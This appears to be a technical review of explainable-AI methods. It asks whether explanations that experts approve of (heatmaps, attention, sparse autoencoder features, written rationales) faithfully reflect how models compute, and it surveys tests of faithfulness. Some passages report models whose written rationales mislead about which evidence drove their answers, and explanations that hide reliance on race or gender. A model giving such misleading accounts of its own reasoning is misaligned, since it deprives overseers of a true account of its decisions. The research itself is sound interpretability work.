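# Whether model explanations that domain experts find useful describe how the model works

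## Model explanations and the experts who check them

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain models' outputs to people. An explanation, in the broadest sense, is any account of why a model gave an output. Explanations are needed because most current models are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with millions or billions of numerical settings. Those settings all come from training on examples, so there is no rule written by a programmer that anyone could look up. A hospital that buys a program for finding tumours can count how often the program is right, but that count doesn't show why it is right or whether it will stay right on a different scanner.

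Many model explanations go to people who know the subject better than they know the model, such as radiologists, protein biologists and loan officers. They tend to check an explanation as they would a junior colleague's reasoning, by asking whether the reasons are good. They need separate evidence to tell whether those reasons produced the model's output.

### Four kinds of explanation

An input attribution gives each input a score for how much it contributed to the output. For an image, the scores are shown as a heatmap, so a doctor might see a scan with a red patch over the region that contributed most. For a row of numbers, the scores are shown as a list. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that recommends a change in medication dose and displays age +0.12, blood pressure −0.08, kidney function +0.15. These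 are Shapley values, which divide the output among the inputs by averaging what each one adds across combinations of the others. Here, kidney function raised the output the most, and blood pressure lowered it. Other methods delete inputs one at a time and record how the output changes, or compute how steeply the output changes when an input changes slightly.

Attention weights come from inside the model. Large language models, and the protein models that biologists use, are mostly transformers, networks in which each position in a sequence (a word, say, or an amino acid) gathers information from other positions at every layer. The attention weights are the proportions in which it draws on those positions. In "the trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big", the position for "it" might give 70% of its weight to "trophy", and a researcher might cite that to explain how the model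 worked out what "it" refers to. But a transformer has many sets of these weights in each layer, so someone has to choose which to show. A large weight also means only that information passed from one position to another, and later layers may not use that information.

Sparse autoencoder features also come from inside, and they exist because single neurons are so hard to make sense of. One neuron typically responds to several unrelated things, and one concept is spread over many neurons, an arrangement that researchers call superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the model's pattern of activity as a combination of a few items from a much longer list, and to rebuild the original pattern from those few. MIT's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models* gives typical sizes: a pattern over 480 neurons becomes a pattern over some 20,000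 nodes. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, write the reconstruction of an activity pattern x as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here b is a constant offset, each d_i is a fixed direction in the space of possible activity, called a feature, and f_i(x) is the strength of that feature for this input. For any input, nearly all the f_i are zero.

People label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly, and the label can be wrong even when the feature corresponds to a real direction in the model's activations. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Metzger, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical feature that responds to "chest pain", "ST segment" (a part of the heart trace) and "troponin" (a blood marker of heart damage). One physician might label it "myocardial infarction" and another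 might label it "unstable angina", which is a different diagnosis.

Written rationales are the most familiar kind of model explanation. A language model answers a question and also produces text that says why, either after the answer or as working before it, called a chain of thought. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives the example of a school sum in which John has five apples and gives two away, and the model states the subtraction before it answers "3". Readers treat this text like a student's working in an exam. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that readers should be careful, because the model generates the explanation by the same process as the answer, with no separate access to information about how that process ran. Chain of thought is a partial exception, because it comes before the answer and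 can affect it.

### What the experts compare them with

Clinicians who work with images have the most concrete reference, an outline that a radiologist has drawn around the lesion. The usual check is how closely the heatmap matches the outline. *Unpacking the Evaluators* (Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia, 2026) shows that this check can be any of several measurements. The reference can be a filled region, its boundary, a box or a single point, and the score can be based on overlap, the position of the hottest pixel, or the share of the heat that falls inside the reference. The same heatmap from the same model can therefore get very different scores. Suppose a lesion covers 100 pixels and a heatmap covers 1,000, including the whole lesion. Intersection over union, the area the two share divided by the total area they cover, is 0.1, which is poor. If the hottest pixel lies in the lesion, the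 "pointing game" score is 1, which is perfect.

Written rationales are checked against clinical guidance. In *T-FIX*, Havaldar, You and colleagues (2025) worked with specialists to list the considerations that matter for a task. One item for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, is that age over 65 raises the risk of rapid decline. A language model then splits each rationale into single claims, discards those with no basis in the patient's data, and scores the rest 1, 0.5 or 0 for how well they match the list. In the paper's opening example, two models both correctly predict a high risk of sepsis. The rationale that cites the patient's age of 37 and visible distress scores low, while the one that cites a temperature of 102°F and a raised heart rate scores high. The lists are "expert" only in a qualified sense, because another AI system drafted them from a literature search and the specialists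 left about 90% of the items unchanged. The score also depends only on the text and the patient's data, so it cannot show whether either model actually used the temperature. Havaldar and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate quality.

Biologists can check explanations of a protein model against curated databases. Swiss-Prot, the best known for proteins, records which stretches of a protein bind a metal, cut a molecule or anchor the chain in a membrane. Simon and Zou compared a protein model's features with these entries and found up to 2,548 features per layer that matched a known concept, against at most 46 single neurons. Attention weights are often compared with the protein's folded shape. Bulloni, Vescio and colleagues (2026), in *From conservation scores to language models*, review work in which up to 63% of an attention head's high-confidence weights joined amino acids that lie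 close together in three dimensions, compared with 1.3% expected by chance. They caution that this kind of correlation does not prove that the model relies on structure for its predictions. A biologist who doubts a database entry can also change the amino acid in the laboratory and see whether the protein still works, but that answers a question about the protein rather than the model.

Credit analysts have less to check an explanation against, because there is no record of the correct reasons for refusing a loan. They rely on their knowledge of lending and, above all, on the direction in which they expect each input to move the predicted risk of default. More debt relative to income should raise the risk, and years of on-time payments should lower it. Analysts will immediately question a list of attributions in which missed payments make an applicant look safer. But their expectations cover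 only the sign of each attribution and a rough order of importance, so they would accept many different lists.

All of these references describe the world. *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explaining the model from explaining the data or the world behind the data. To show why this matters, the paper repeats a classic example of an image classifier that learned to recognise huskies by the snow around them. Snow was a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training pictures but has nothing to do with whether the animal is a husky. Even if a vet outlined every husky perfectly, the outlines would not show that the classifier relied on snow.

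### Useful, convincing, correct about the model

Domain agreement is how closely an explanation's content matches what the field knows, as measured by any of the comparisons above. It can be scored against the field's records, whether or not the explanation persuades anyone.

Judged usefulness is an expert's opinion that an explanation helps. *Fusion-Based Brain Tumor Classification Using Deep Learning and Explainable AI* (2025) measured the overlap between heatmaps and tumour outlines, and also asked three radiologists to rate, on five-point scales, how much they trusted the prediction and how clear and clinically meaningful the explanation was. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) holds that only studies with medical professionals can assess usefulness. Such studies can record judged usefulness through ratings, but they can also record measured usefulness, which is an improvement in the expert's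 decisions or predictions when the explanation is on the screen. Measured usefulness is closer to what Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls utility, meaning whether the explanation helps users achieve their goal, such as a more accurate decision.

The remaining two terms, plausibility and faithfulness, come from natural language processing (NLP), the study of language by computer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) defined plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They complained that researchers kept conflating the two, often without saying which they meant. They argued that human judgement of an explanation's quality measures plausibility and should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, because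 people who could tell by looking whether the explanation was right would already understand the model and would not need it. On similar grounds, they ruled out judging faithfulness against human-provided correct answers, which reflect what the model *should* do rather than what it does. They also did not accept better performance by users as evidence of faithfulness.

In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), clinicians scored written explanations for faithfulness with the underlying analyses open in another window. Their agreement with one another was −0.06, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was also low on concept quality (+0.04) and actionability (+0.18), so the whole task was hard, and the paper attributes this to borderline cases and personal rating habits. The study still provides no evidence that clinicians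 can recognise faithfulness on sight. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary brain-scan classifier with one whose training had improved the match between its heatmaps and the annotated tumours. The new heatmaps did better on one automated test of faithfulness, worse on another and equally well on a third, so closer agreement with the annotations brought no clear gain in faithfulness.

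Jacovi and Goldberg's "reasoning process" can refer to two levels of mechanism, namely which inputs the output depends on and which internal steps compute it. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, count both input features and model structures among the possible causes of a prediction. They also warn that "what is known" does not imply "what is used", which is especially important for explanations of internal steps. A translation model may carry information about grammar in its internal activity without using it to translate. Similarly, a feature that matches "zinc finger" in Swiss-Prot shows that the information is present in the protein model, but a further experiment is needed to show whether any prediction depends on it.

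The literature uses "plausibility" inconsistently, which leads to misreadings. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) credits Jacovi and Goldberg's definition but then treats plausibility as domain agreement, meaning that human and machine explanations agree in content, which a computer can score as overlap. This narrower usage is widespread. The paper cites a review of explanation methods published from 2014 to 2020 in which 68 of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation used plausibility, more than used any other criterion. Agarwal and colleagues call an explanation plausible if it is coherent with human reasoning, which falls somewhere between Jacovi and Goldberg's definition and domain agreement. The distinction matters when readers differ in expertise. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a layperson may find a diagnosis full of technical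 terms convincing while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning in it. The diagnosis is then more plausible to the layperson than to the doctor, although its agreement with medical knowledge is the same for both.

The term "alignment" has several meanings. Karagoz and colleagues use it for the match between a heatmap and an annotation, while Havaldar and colleagues use "expert alignment" for the match between written claims and specialists' criteria. In AI safety, alignment usually means that a model's goals are the ones its developers intended, and an alignment audit investigates whether a model has hidden goals or harmful tendencies. A classifier's perfect score for alignment in the heatmap sense would have no bearing on such an audit. Faithfulness also has other names, most commonly "fidelity".

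### One X-ray classifier, four outcomes

In a hypothetical case, a team trains a classifier to detect pneumonia from 2,000 chest X-rays. Half come from a large hospital where technicians place a small metal letter in the corner of each X-ray, and 800 of those 1,000 patients have pneumonia. The other half come from an outpatient clinic that doesn't use the letter, and 100 of those patients have pneumonia. A model that ignored the lungs and predicted pneumonia only when the letter was present would be right on 800 hospital X-rays and 900 clinic X-rays, an accuracy of 85%.

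So training might produce a model that uses the lung or one that uses the mark, and the heatmap might highlight either one.

| The output depends on | The heatmap highlights | Domain agreement | Faithful? | When a radiologist checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | Lung | High | Yes | Approves a sound model |
| Mark | Mark | Low | Yes | Objects, and the team finds the shortcut |
| Lung | Mark | Low | No | Objects, and a sound model takes the blame |
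| Mark | Lung | High | No | Approves, and the shortcut goes into use |

A faithful heatmap that highlights the mark is very useful because it exposes the fault before any patient is affected. Real cases of this type include a pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as safer than others. An unfaithful heatmap that highlights the mark wastes time because the team looks for a shortcut the model doesn't use. They may scrap a good classifier as a result, although they are at least examining the model.

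The dangerous case is one where the heatmap highlights the lung but the model uses the metal letters on the X-ray. The radiologist sees that the heatmap highlights the area a colleague would examine, and signs off. The classifier then goes to a third hospital, which uses no metal letters, and misses every case of pneumonia. The radiologist made no medical error. A sound model with a faithful heatmap would have produced the same picture, so medical knowledge could not have helped the radiologist tell the flawed model from a sound one.

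*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, notes that a heatmap may overlap a lesion because of the image's structure, its preprocessing, or the network's built-in tendencies. Karagoz and colleagues mention methods that behave like edge detectors and can score well against annotations while barely responding to the model's parameters. A chest X-ray has many edges and the lungs take up much of it, so such a method could highlight the lungs while revealing little about the model.

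Jacovi and Goldberg wrote that a plausible but unfaithful interpretation may be the worst case. Their example was a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. Lyu and colleagues describe work on credit prediction showing that an unfaithful explanation can hide a model's reliance on race or gender. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton (2025) found cases in medical question answering where the model's written rationale was misleading about which evidence had influenced its answer.

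The table simplifies how real models behave. A classifier may take most of its signal from the mark and some from the lung, in which case a heatmap on the lung is partly right. Jacovi and Goldberg expected this and asked researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model will leave something out. The example also covers only which parts of the image the model uses, not what it detects there. Even when the output does depend on the lung, a heatmap on the lung would look right whether the model was responding to the cloudy patch that a radiologist calls pneumonia or to something else in the same pixels, such as the posture of patients too ill to stand for the X-ray.

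## How to test whether an explanation describes the model

A radiologist who sees a heatmap over the lung can't tell whether the classifier used the lung or the metal letter in the corner of the X-ray. An engineer can test this by painting over the letter and running the image again. In most tests of faithfulness, the tester likewise changes the input, a part inside the model or the model's weights, and checks whether the output or the explanation changes as it should. Knowing how they should change is the hard part, and each kind of test can give wrong answers in known ways.

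### Deleting and inserting inputs

The deletion test starts from a heatmap's ranking of the patches in an image. The tester blanks the top-ranked patch, then the next, and after each step records the model's confidence in its original answer. If the ranking is right, confidence should fall early, so the area under the confidence curve should be small. The insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the top-ranked patches first, so confidence should rise quickly and the area should be large. *RISE* (2018), which popularised the two tests, offered them as a replacement for human judges. For text, researchers often remove words in a single step. Sun describes two such measures. Comprehensiveness is the loss of confidence when the highlighted words are removed, and sufficiency is how well the prediction holds up when only those words remain.

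These tests show only which inputs the output depends on, but that can be enough to expose the most dangerous of the four X-ray cases, in which the heatmap highlights the lung but the model uses the letter. Blanking the lung then leaves the answer "pneumonia" in place. The breast MRI study, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, shows a milder version in a real classifier. Every method that explained a particular diagnosis highlighted the lesion on a malignant scan, but across the test set these methods differed a good deal in how well they ranked the inputs the model needed. The two best had a deletion score of 0.336 and the others scored 0.41 or more, where lower is better and a random ranking scored 0.512.

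Those scores depend on how the patches are blanked out. A network trained on complete scans has never processed one with black squares in it, so its confidence may fall because the evidence is gone or because the image is unfamiliar. When the same study filled patches with black, Grad-CAM (a common heatmap method, which weights the activity in a late layer by its effect on the answer) scored 0.347 and a random ranking scored 0.355. The study also tested the same heatmaps with attention masking, which makes the transformer skip a patch altogether, and the scores were 0.336 and 0.512. With black fill, deleting patches at random did about as much damage as deleting the ones Grad-CAM ranked highest, probably because any black square disrupted the model, so a researcher who had tried only black fill would have concluded that Grad-CAM was useless.

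*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proved that the choice of fill matters even for a linear model. Suppose the output is 3x₁ + x₂ and the input is x₁ = 0.1, x₂ = 0.9. Setting x₁ to zero changes the output by 0.3 and setting x₂ to zero changes it by 0.9, so a good explanation should rank x₂ first. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 to each input instead changes the output by an average of 1.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, so a good explanation should rank x₁ first. Both rankings are valid, because x₂ contributes more to this particular output and the output is more sensitive to x₁. Readers need to know the fill to tell which of the two a deletion score measured.

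Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 attribution methods on a standard image classifier and found that deletion rankings changed with the fill used to replace removed pixels. Insertion rankings were steadier, but this was because an insertion test begins with an image made entirely of fill, and 80% of the methods' score came from images still far outside the training distribution. The fills that kept images realistic also removed less information, and no existing fill did well at both. With most fills, the classifier made confident predictions even on images that contained only fill. Picard and colleagues therefore computed a separate fill for each model, an image that brings the activity in the model's second-to-last layer to zero. This improved the trade-off, but it also means that different models are no longer tested with the same fill.

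*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) challenged the insertion score in a different way, by optimising heatmaps directly for it and then examining the model's internal computation behind the high scores. A heatmap could score very well even when the model used different internal computation to reach its answer than it had used on the original image. A high insertion score therefore shows only that the retained pixels are enough to produce the answer in that particular series of altered images.

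### Ablating and patching internal parts

A tester can also intervene inside the network, overriding the activity of one neuron, attention head or autoencoder feature while the model runs and checking whether the output changes. The replacement value can be zero, the part's average over many inputs, or its value on another input (a resample ablation). Activation patching is a more targeted version that uses two prompts differing in one respect. The tester records a part's activity on the first prompt and copies it into the run on the second. If the answer moves towards the first prompt's answer, the part carried the difference.

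Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that these are all the same intervention at different strengths, and that researchers rarely know which strength they have applied. Their scale is

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

where v is the value that the tester forces on the part, m is the midpoint of its values on the two prompts, and Δ is its value on the other prompt minus its value on this one. Leaving the part alone gives λ = 1, and a full swap gives λ = −1. At λ = 0 the part sits at the midpoint and carries no information about which prompt it is in.

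Suppose a made-up neuron has activity 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false counterpart, so the midpoint is 3. If a researcher "removes" the neuron by setting it to zero while the model reads the true statement, Δ is −4 and λ is −1.5, which pushes the neuron further towards "false" than the false statement itself would. On the false statement, Δ is +4 and λ is +1.5, so zeroing strengthens the signal for "false". The researcher meant to delete the neuron's information but pushed it towards "false" on both prompts. The standard ablations are still usable, but a large effect from zeroing may be due as much to the choice of zero as to the part being tested.

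If ablating or patching part of a model changes its answer, that part has a causal role in producing the answer, at least under that intervention. This is evidence about the model's internal steps, which deleting inputs can't provide. It doesn't show whether a feature's label is correct, though, because ablating the feature has the same effect whatever it is called.

### When removal changes nothing

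A null result doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the part. Suppose a model receives three cues, A, B and C, each present or absent. It outputs 1 if A or B is present, and C doesn't affect the output. In the X-ray example, A could be the metal letter, B the hospital's name printed along the edge, and C the width of the border. All three are present in this image.

| Cues removed | Output |
|---|---|
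| None | 1 |
| A | 1 |
| B | 1 |
| C | 1 |
| A and B | 0 |
| A and C | 1 |
| B and C | 1 |

Removing one cue at a time doesn't change the output, so a one-at-a-time test scores A, B and C at zero, although the model uses A and B. Removing A and B together lowers the output by 1, while their separate effects add up to 0, and this difference indicates that the two cues are redundant. The table also shows that B can be distinguished from C by removing A first, because removing B then lowers the output and removing C still doesn't. An insertion test would also have revealed the problem, since restoring either A or B alone to an empty image returns the output to 1. A null ablation supports only the claim that the output didn't need the removed part while everything else was in place.

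Real networks compensate for disabled parts more often than their designers expected. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that disabling one attention layer in a language model led another layer to increase its effect. The model had been trained without dropout, a technique that switches off units at random during training, which some researchers had thought caused this compensation.

The best-studied case is a small language model, GPT-2 small, completing the sentence "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads contribute most to the output "Mary". The model prefers "Mary" over "John" by a margin of 2.57 between the two output scores, and Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28. Eight backup heads compensate for most of the loss. Removing the three together with the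 eight does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Someone who tested only the three main heads would have concluded that they matter little.

Gong and colleagues also proved that tests on the intact model may not reveal a backup, because a completely dormant backup can have the same activity, gradient and (zero) ablation effect as a part that does nothing. Their method, the comparison from the table, removes the known parts first, then each candidate in turn, and ranks the candidates by how much their effect has grown. On GPT-2 small it ranked a true backup above another head 94% of the time, against 67% for the best score taken from the intact model (chance is 50%). When they instead began by removing three other heads, chosen to do similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%. So the method works when the investigator already knows one member of the redundant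 group, which is often not the case. Searching without that knowledge takes a lot of computation. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and current models are far larger.

Researchers disagree about what the backups do before an ablation. Gong and colleagues call them dormant. Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of an intervention on the one or two neurons that mattered most to a true-or-false judgement in four language models, and measured 81 directions downstream. The contributions of 68 changed in proportion to the intervention's strength, and 52 of those moved in the opposite direction to the main neurons. On this account, many "backups" oppose the main signal in the intact model and stop doing so when it disappears. The same pattern held for seven of the ten heads they could test in the GPT-2 circuit. An ordinary ablation uses only one intervention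 strength, so it can't distinguish a component that switches on from one that was already opposing the signal.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) treats self-repair as a limited problem for ablation. Repair is usually partial, and a few parts matter so much more than the rest that they still stand out when ablation underestimates them. The paper acknowledges that repair is sometimes complete, or even overshoots, and that ablation can misclassify borderline parts. Such errors are tolerable in a rough map of a circuit, but less so when certifying that a model does *not* use an applicant's race, because that claim depends entirely on ablation finding no effect.

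### Randomisation tests

A randomisation test replaces a network's trained weights with random ones and measures the change in the explanation rather than in the output. If a method draws the same heatmap with both sets of weights, the heatmap can't be describing anything the network learned.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues ran two versions of the test. In one, they replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output end, and recomputed the heatmap at each stage. In the other, they shuffled the training labels and trained the network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, so it fitted the data without learning anything true about the classes. The heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Those from Guided Backprop, which computes gradients but discards negative signals on the way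 back through the network, and from a hybrid of it with Grad-CAM hardly changed however many layers they randomised. The maps from these two methods resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no training or model.

Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Whether it passed the test depended on how one compared the heatmaps, and comparing them by eye gave the wrong answer. After randomisation, a person could still make out the bird in the heatmap, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores, ignoring sign, stayed similar. But when the signs were included, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero.

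*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the results also depend on the images. It used constructed pictures containing two objects and networks trained to classify them by only one. On these pictures, Guided Backprop highlighted the object that determined the label, and it passed the test because its maps differed visibly from those for a random network. It plausibly failed on ordinary photographs because, when a single object is in the middle, a map of the edges looks much like a map of what the network uses. The 2018 result therefore holds for the pictures that Adebayo and colleagues used, and a method that failed on them may still respond to the model on other pictures.

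Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the idea to sparse autoencoders. They trained the autoencoders as usual but randomised the underlying language model. In one variant, they redrew all the model's weights from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. A second variant did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the model's input and output. The third was the model before training. A separate language model then wrote a label for each feature based on the text that activated it, and the score measured how well the label identified the words that activated the feature. Trained and random models received similar scores, especially among the larger models (up to 6.9 billion parameters). A control that replaced each word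 with new random noise every time it appeared scored near chance, as expected.

A random network can't write a sentence, but an autoencoder can still find features in it that have correct labels. This is possible because random weights turn the same word into much the same pattern each time, and the autoencoder can find that pattern. If a feature is active only on the word "watermelon", the label "watermelon" is correct, but it describes the input text and nothing that the model learned. Heap and colleagues found support for this explanation when they measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different words. The spread grew in later layers of the trained models, while features in the random models tended to stay on one word or a few. This measurement separated the trained models from the random ones, but the score that researchers usually report did not. Biologists can also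 compare trained protein models with random ones.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did the reverse, keeping the trained language model and fixing parts of the autoencoder at random values. An autoencoder's encoder determines which features are active on a given input, and its decoder holds the direction each feature stands for. The table gives results for a common autoencoder design on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google.

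| Autoencoder | Random part | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | None | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | Feature directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Feature directions, free to move slightly | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | Input patterns that activate each feature | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Variance explained measures how well the autoencoder rebuilds the model's activity. Sparse probing tests whether a single feature can predict a concept, such as the language of a text, where guessing would score 0.50. Causal editing swaps feature values between two inputs to test whether one fact changes in the model's output (Paris is now in Japan) while the others stay the same (people there still speak French).

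The paper's headline figures compare trained autoencoders with the best baseline on each measure. The baselines scored 0.87 against the trained autoencoders' 0.90 for automatic interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. As the table shows, no single baseline achieved both the probing and the editing score. The abstract's claim that the baselines "match" trained autoencoders is a little generous, because in the appendix the trained ones were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, which leaves up to 36% of each direction's squared length free for learning. But when Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, which leaves under 10%, probing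 still scored 0.64 and editing 0.68. The gap between a trained autoencoder and a mostly random one is real, but much smaller than a good measure of quality should show.

Both papers criticise the scores, but neither concludes that autoencoders find nothing. A label's score of 0.90 is much less impressive if the random baseline scores 0.87, and readers can't judge this without seeing the baseline. Randomisation tests are also better at rejecting a method than at approving one, because any method whose output varies with the weights will pass, even if the variation is uninformative.

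### Counterfactual prediction

Another approach is counterfactual prediction, in which an observer sees an explanation and predicts the model's answer to a changed input, and the tester runs the model to check. If a credit model refuses an applicant and the explanation cites two missed payments, the observer should expect a different answer, or at least a lower predicted risk, when the input is changed to show those payments made on time. A second observer makes the same predictions without the explanation. If the first observer predicts more accurately, the explanation supplied information about the model.

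Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a close relative of this test with 1,150 online participants, using new images instead of edited ones. Each participant studied images alongside the classifier's answers, with or without heatmaps, and then predicted its answers to images they hadn't seen. The score after K training images is

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x))}{P(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x))}$$

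Here f(x) is the classifier's answer, ψ^(K) is the prediction of a person who trained on K images with heatmaps, and ψ^(0) is the prediction of a person who trained on the same images without heatmaps. A score above 1 means the heatmaps helped.

Two precautions in this design also matter for other tests. Participants never saw a heatmap during the test, because a heatmap can reveal the classifier's answer without explaining it. In the husky-and-wolf task, the classifier was wrong on half the images, so participants who simply named the animal would have predicted its answers no better than chance. The second precaution would be even more important in a test on doctors, because a good radiologist can predict most of a good classifier's answers by reading the scan and would score well regardless of the explanation.

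The results varied by task. The husky classifier relied on the background, and after three rounds, people who had trained with Grad-CAM heatmaps predicted 84% of its answers, compared with 63% for those who had trained without heatmaps. On a task of sorting leaves into two plant families, the gains were smaller and a different method did best. No method helped people predict how a classifier confused kit foxes with red foxes. Colin and colleagues suspect that heatmaps show people where to look but not what the classifier detected there, which doesn't help much when both foxes have ears in the same place. On two of the three tasks, participants who trained with heatmaps unrelated to the classifier did slightly worse than those who trained without any.

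An explanation can fail this test because it is unfaithful, or because it is faithful but too vague or complicated for people to use, so a failure is hard to interpret. Passing shows that the explanation conveys something true about how the model's outputs depend on its inputs, but it doesn't establish what steps the model takes internally.

Written explanations can be tested without an observer. Sun describes a test in which the researcher inserts a word into the input. If the model's answer changes, a faithful explanation should mention that word. This catches explanations that cite something other than what changed the answer. Critics reply that the test measures only whether the answer and the explanation are consistent with each other, because different computations may have produced them.

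The labels on autoencoder features also imply predictions, because a feature labelled "harmful requests" ought to be active on harmful requests in general. The examples that people use to label a feature don't show the cases it misses. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new text in the style of each feature's examples and counted how often the feature was active. Of 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human raters judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, close to the 83% for genuine ones, so poor imitation doesn't explain the failures. Most well-labelled features were active on more than half of the new texts, but if the "harmful requests" feature were one of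 the others, an investigator who saw it inactive could not infer that the request was harmless.

### Models with a planted cause

All of these tests are ways to check an explanation without knowing the right one in advance. Researchers can also build cases where they do know it. The two-object pictures were one example, because the training made one object the cause of the label and the other irrelevant. Sun describes tasks designed so that a correct answer shows which intermediate calculations the model must have performed, so researchers can check its written reasoning against them.

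Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial activity whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 feature directions in a space of 100 dimensions, generated activity by adding up about 20 of them at a time, and trained autoencoders of the right size to recover them. When the features varied in frequency, as they do in real models, four designs all explained 71% of the variance, which would normally count as success. But three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them the most frequent, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, and one of the other three designs recovered 3 features out of 3,200.

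This is the most direct evidence in the section that a good score can accompany a wrong explanation, because the right answer was known. Results from an artificial case may not carry over to a real one, however. TopK led in the artificial case, but on activity from a real language model its frozen variants again came close to the fully trained one, which weakens the case for preferring it. Planting a cause in the training data also doesn't guarantee that the model will rely on it alone. A model trained on pictures where the metal letter predicts pneumonia can learn to use the letter, but it may also use the lung. The researcher has to confirm that the model uses the letter, usually by adding and removing it and watching the output, which is an ablation with the problems already described.

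### When the tests disagree

Even tests of the same type can rank methods differently. In the breast MRI study, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score and tied for the best deletion score over the whole image, but Gradient Attention Rollout did better over the first 30% of patches. Colin and colleagues found that deletion scores were a poor guide to whether a heatmap helped people predict the classifier's output and that, if anything, the methods with the best deletion scores helped less.

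Some disagreement between tests is expected. In the three-cue example, deleting only A shows that the output didn't need it, while inserting only A shows that it was sufficient, and both results are accurate. A developer who wants to know whether removing the metal letters will fix the classifier needs the deletion result, and one who worries about a hospital where only the letter appears needs the insertion result. With black fill, however, the test itself was at fault, as we can tell because a random ranking scored almost as well as the real ones.

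Sun trained models to do better on one test of chain-of-thought faithfulness and then checked them on others. Some of the tests edit the written reasoning, while others make the model unlearn the knowledge in a reasoning step. Both kinds check whether the answer changes. Improvement on one editing test didn't reliably carry over to the rest, and the two groups were related but far from interchangeable. A developer who reports that training made a model's reasoning "more faithful" may therefore have improved only its score on one test. The unlearning tests may also be flawed, since Sun cites work in which unlearning irrelevant or shuffled text changed the scores substantially.

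## What an expert's approval shows

Few of the people who judge explanations can run any of these tests. A radiologist has the scan, the heatmap and years of training, but usually can't randomise the classifier's weights or feed it altered scans. The evidence a hospital's buyers get is therefore often a report that experts approved of the explanations. How much their approval shows about the model depends on an argument that people rarely write out.

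### From approval to mechanism

The argument has four premises:

1. The expert knows the true causes, for instance which signs on an X-ray mean pneumonia.
2. The model is accurate.
3. An accurate model relies on the true causes.
4. If the model had relied on something else, the explanation would have looked different.

So an explanation that the expert approves of probably shows which inputs the model's output depends on. The argument doesn't establish anything about the model's internal steps, because none of its premises are about them.

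Anyone certain of the first three premises would know, without seeing a heatmap, that a pneumonia classifier uses the lung. In practice, people doubt that the model relies on the right causes and want to use the heatmap to check. That works only if a model that used the metal letter would have produced a different heatmap, so the argument depends most on its last premise.

Experts' knowledge is most reliable for textbook diagnoses. In other tasks, experts disagree about the reasons for the same decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of hate speech, where annotators with different backgrounds give different labels and different reasons, several of which may be valid. The model may also have found a real cause that the field hasn't, in which case the expert may reject an accurate explanation and approve of a false one. The evidence from biology and credit is relevant to whether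 experts know the right reasons, as are the cases below of faithful explanations that experts would reject.

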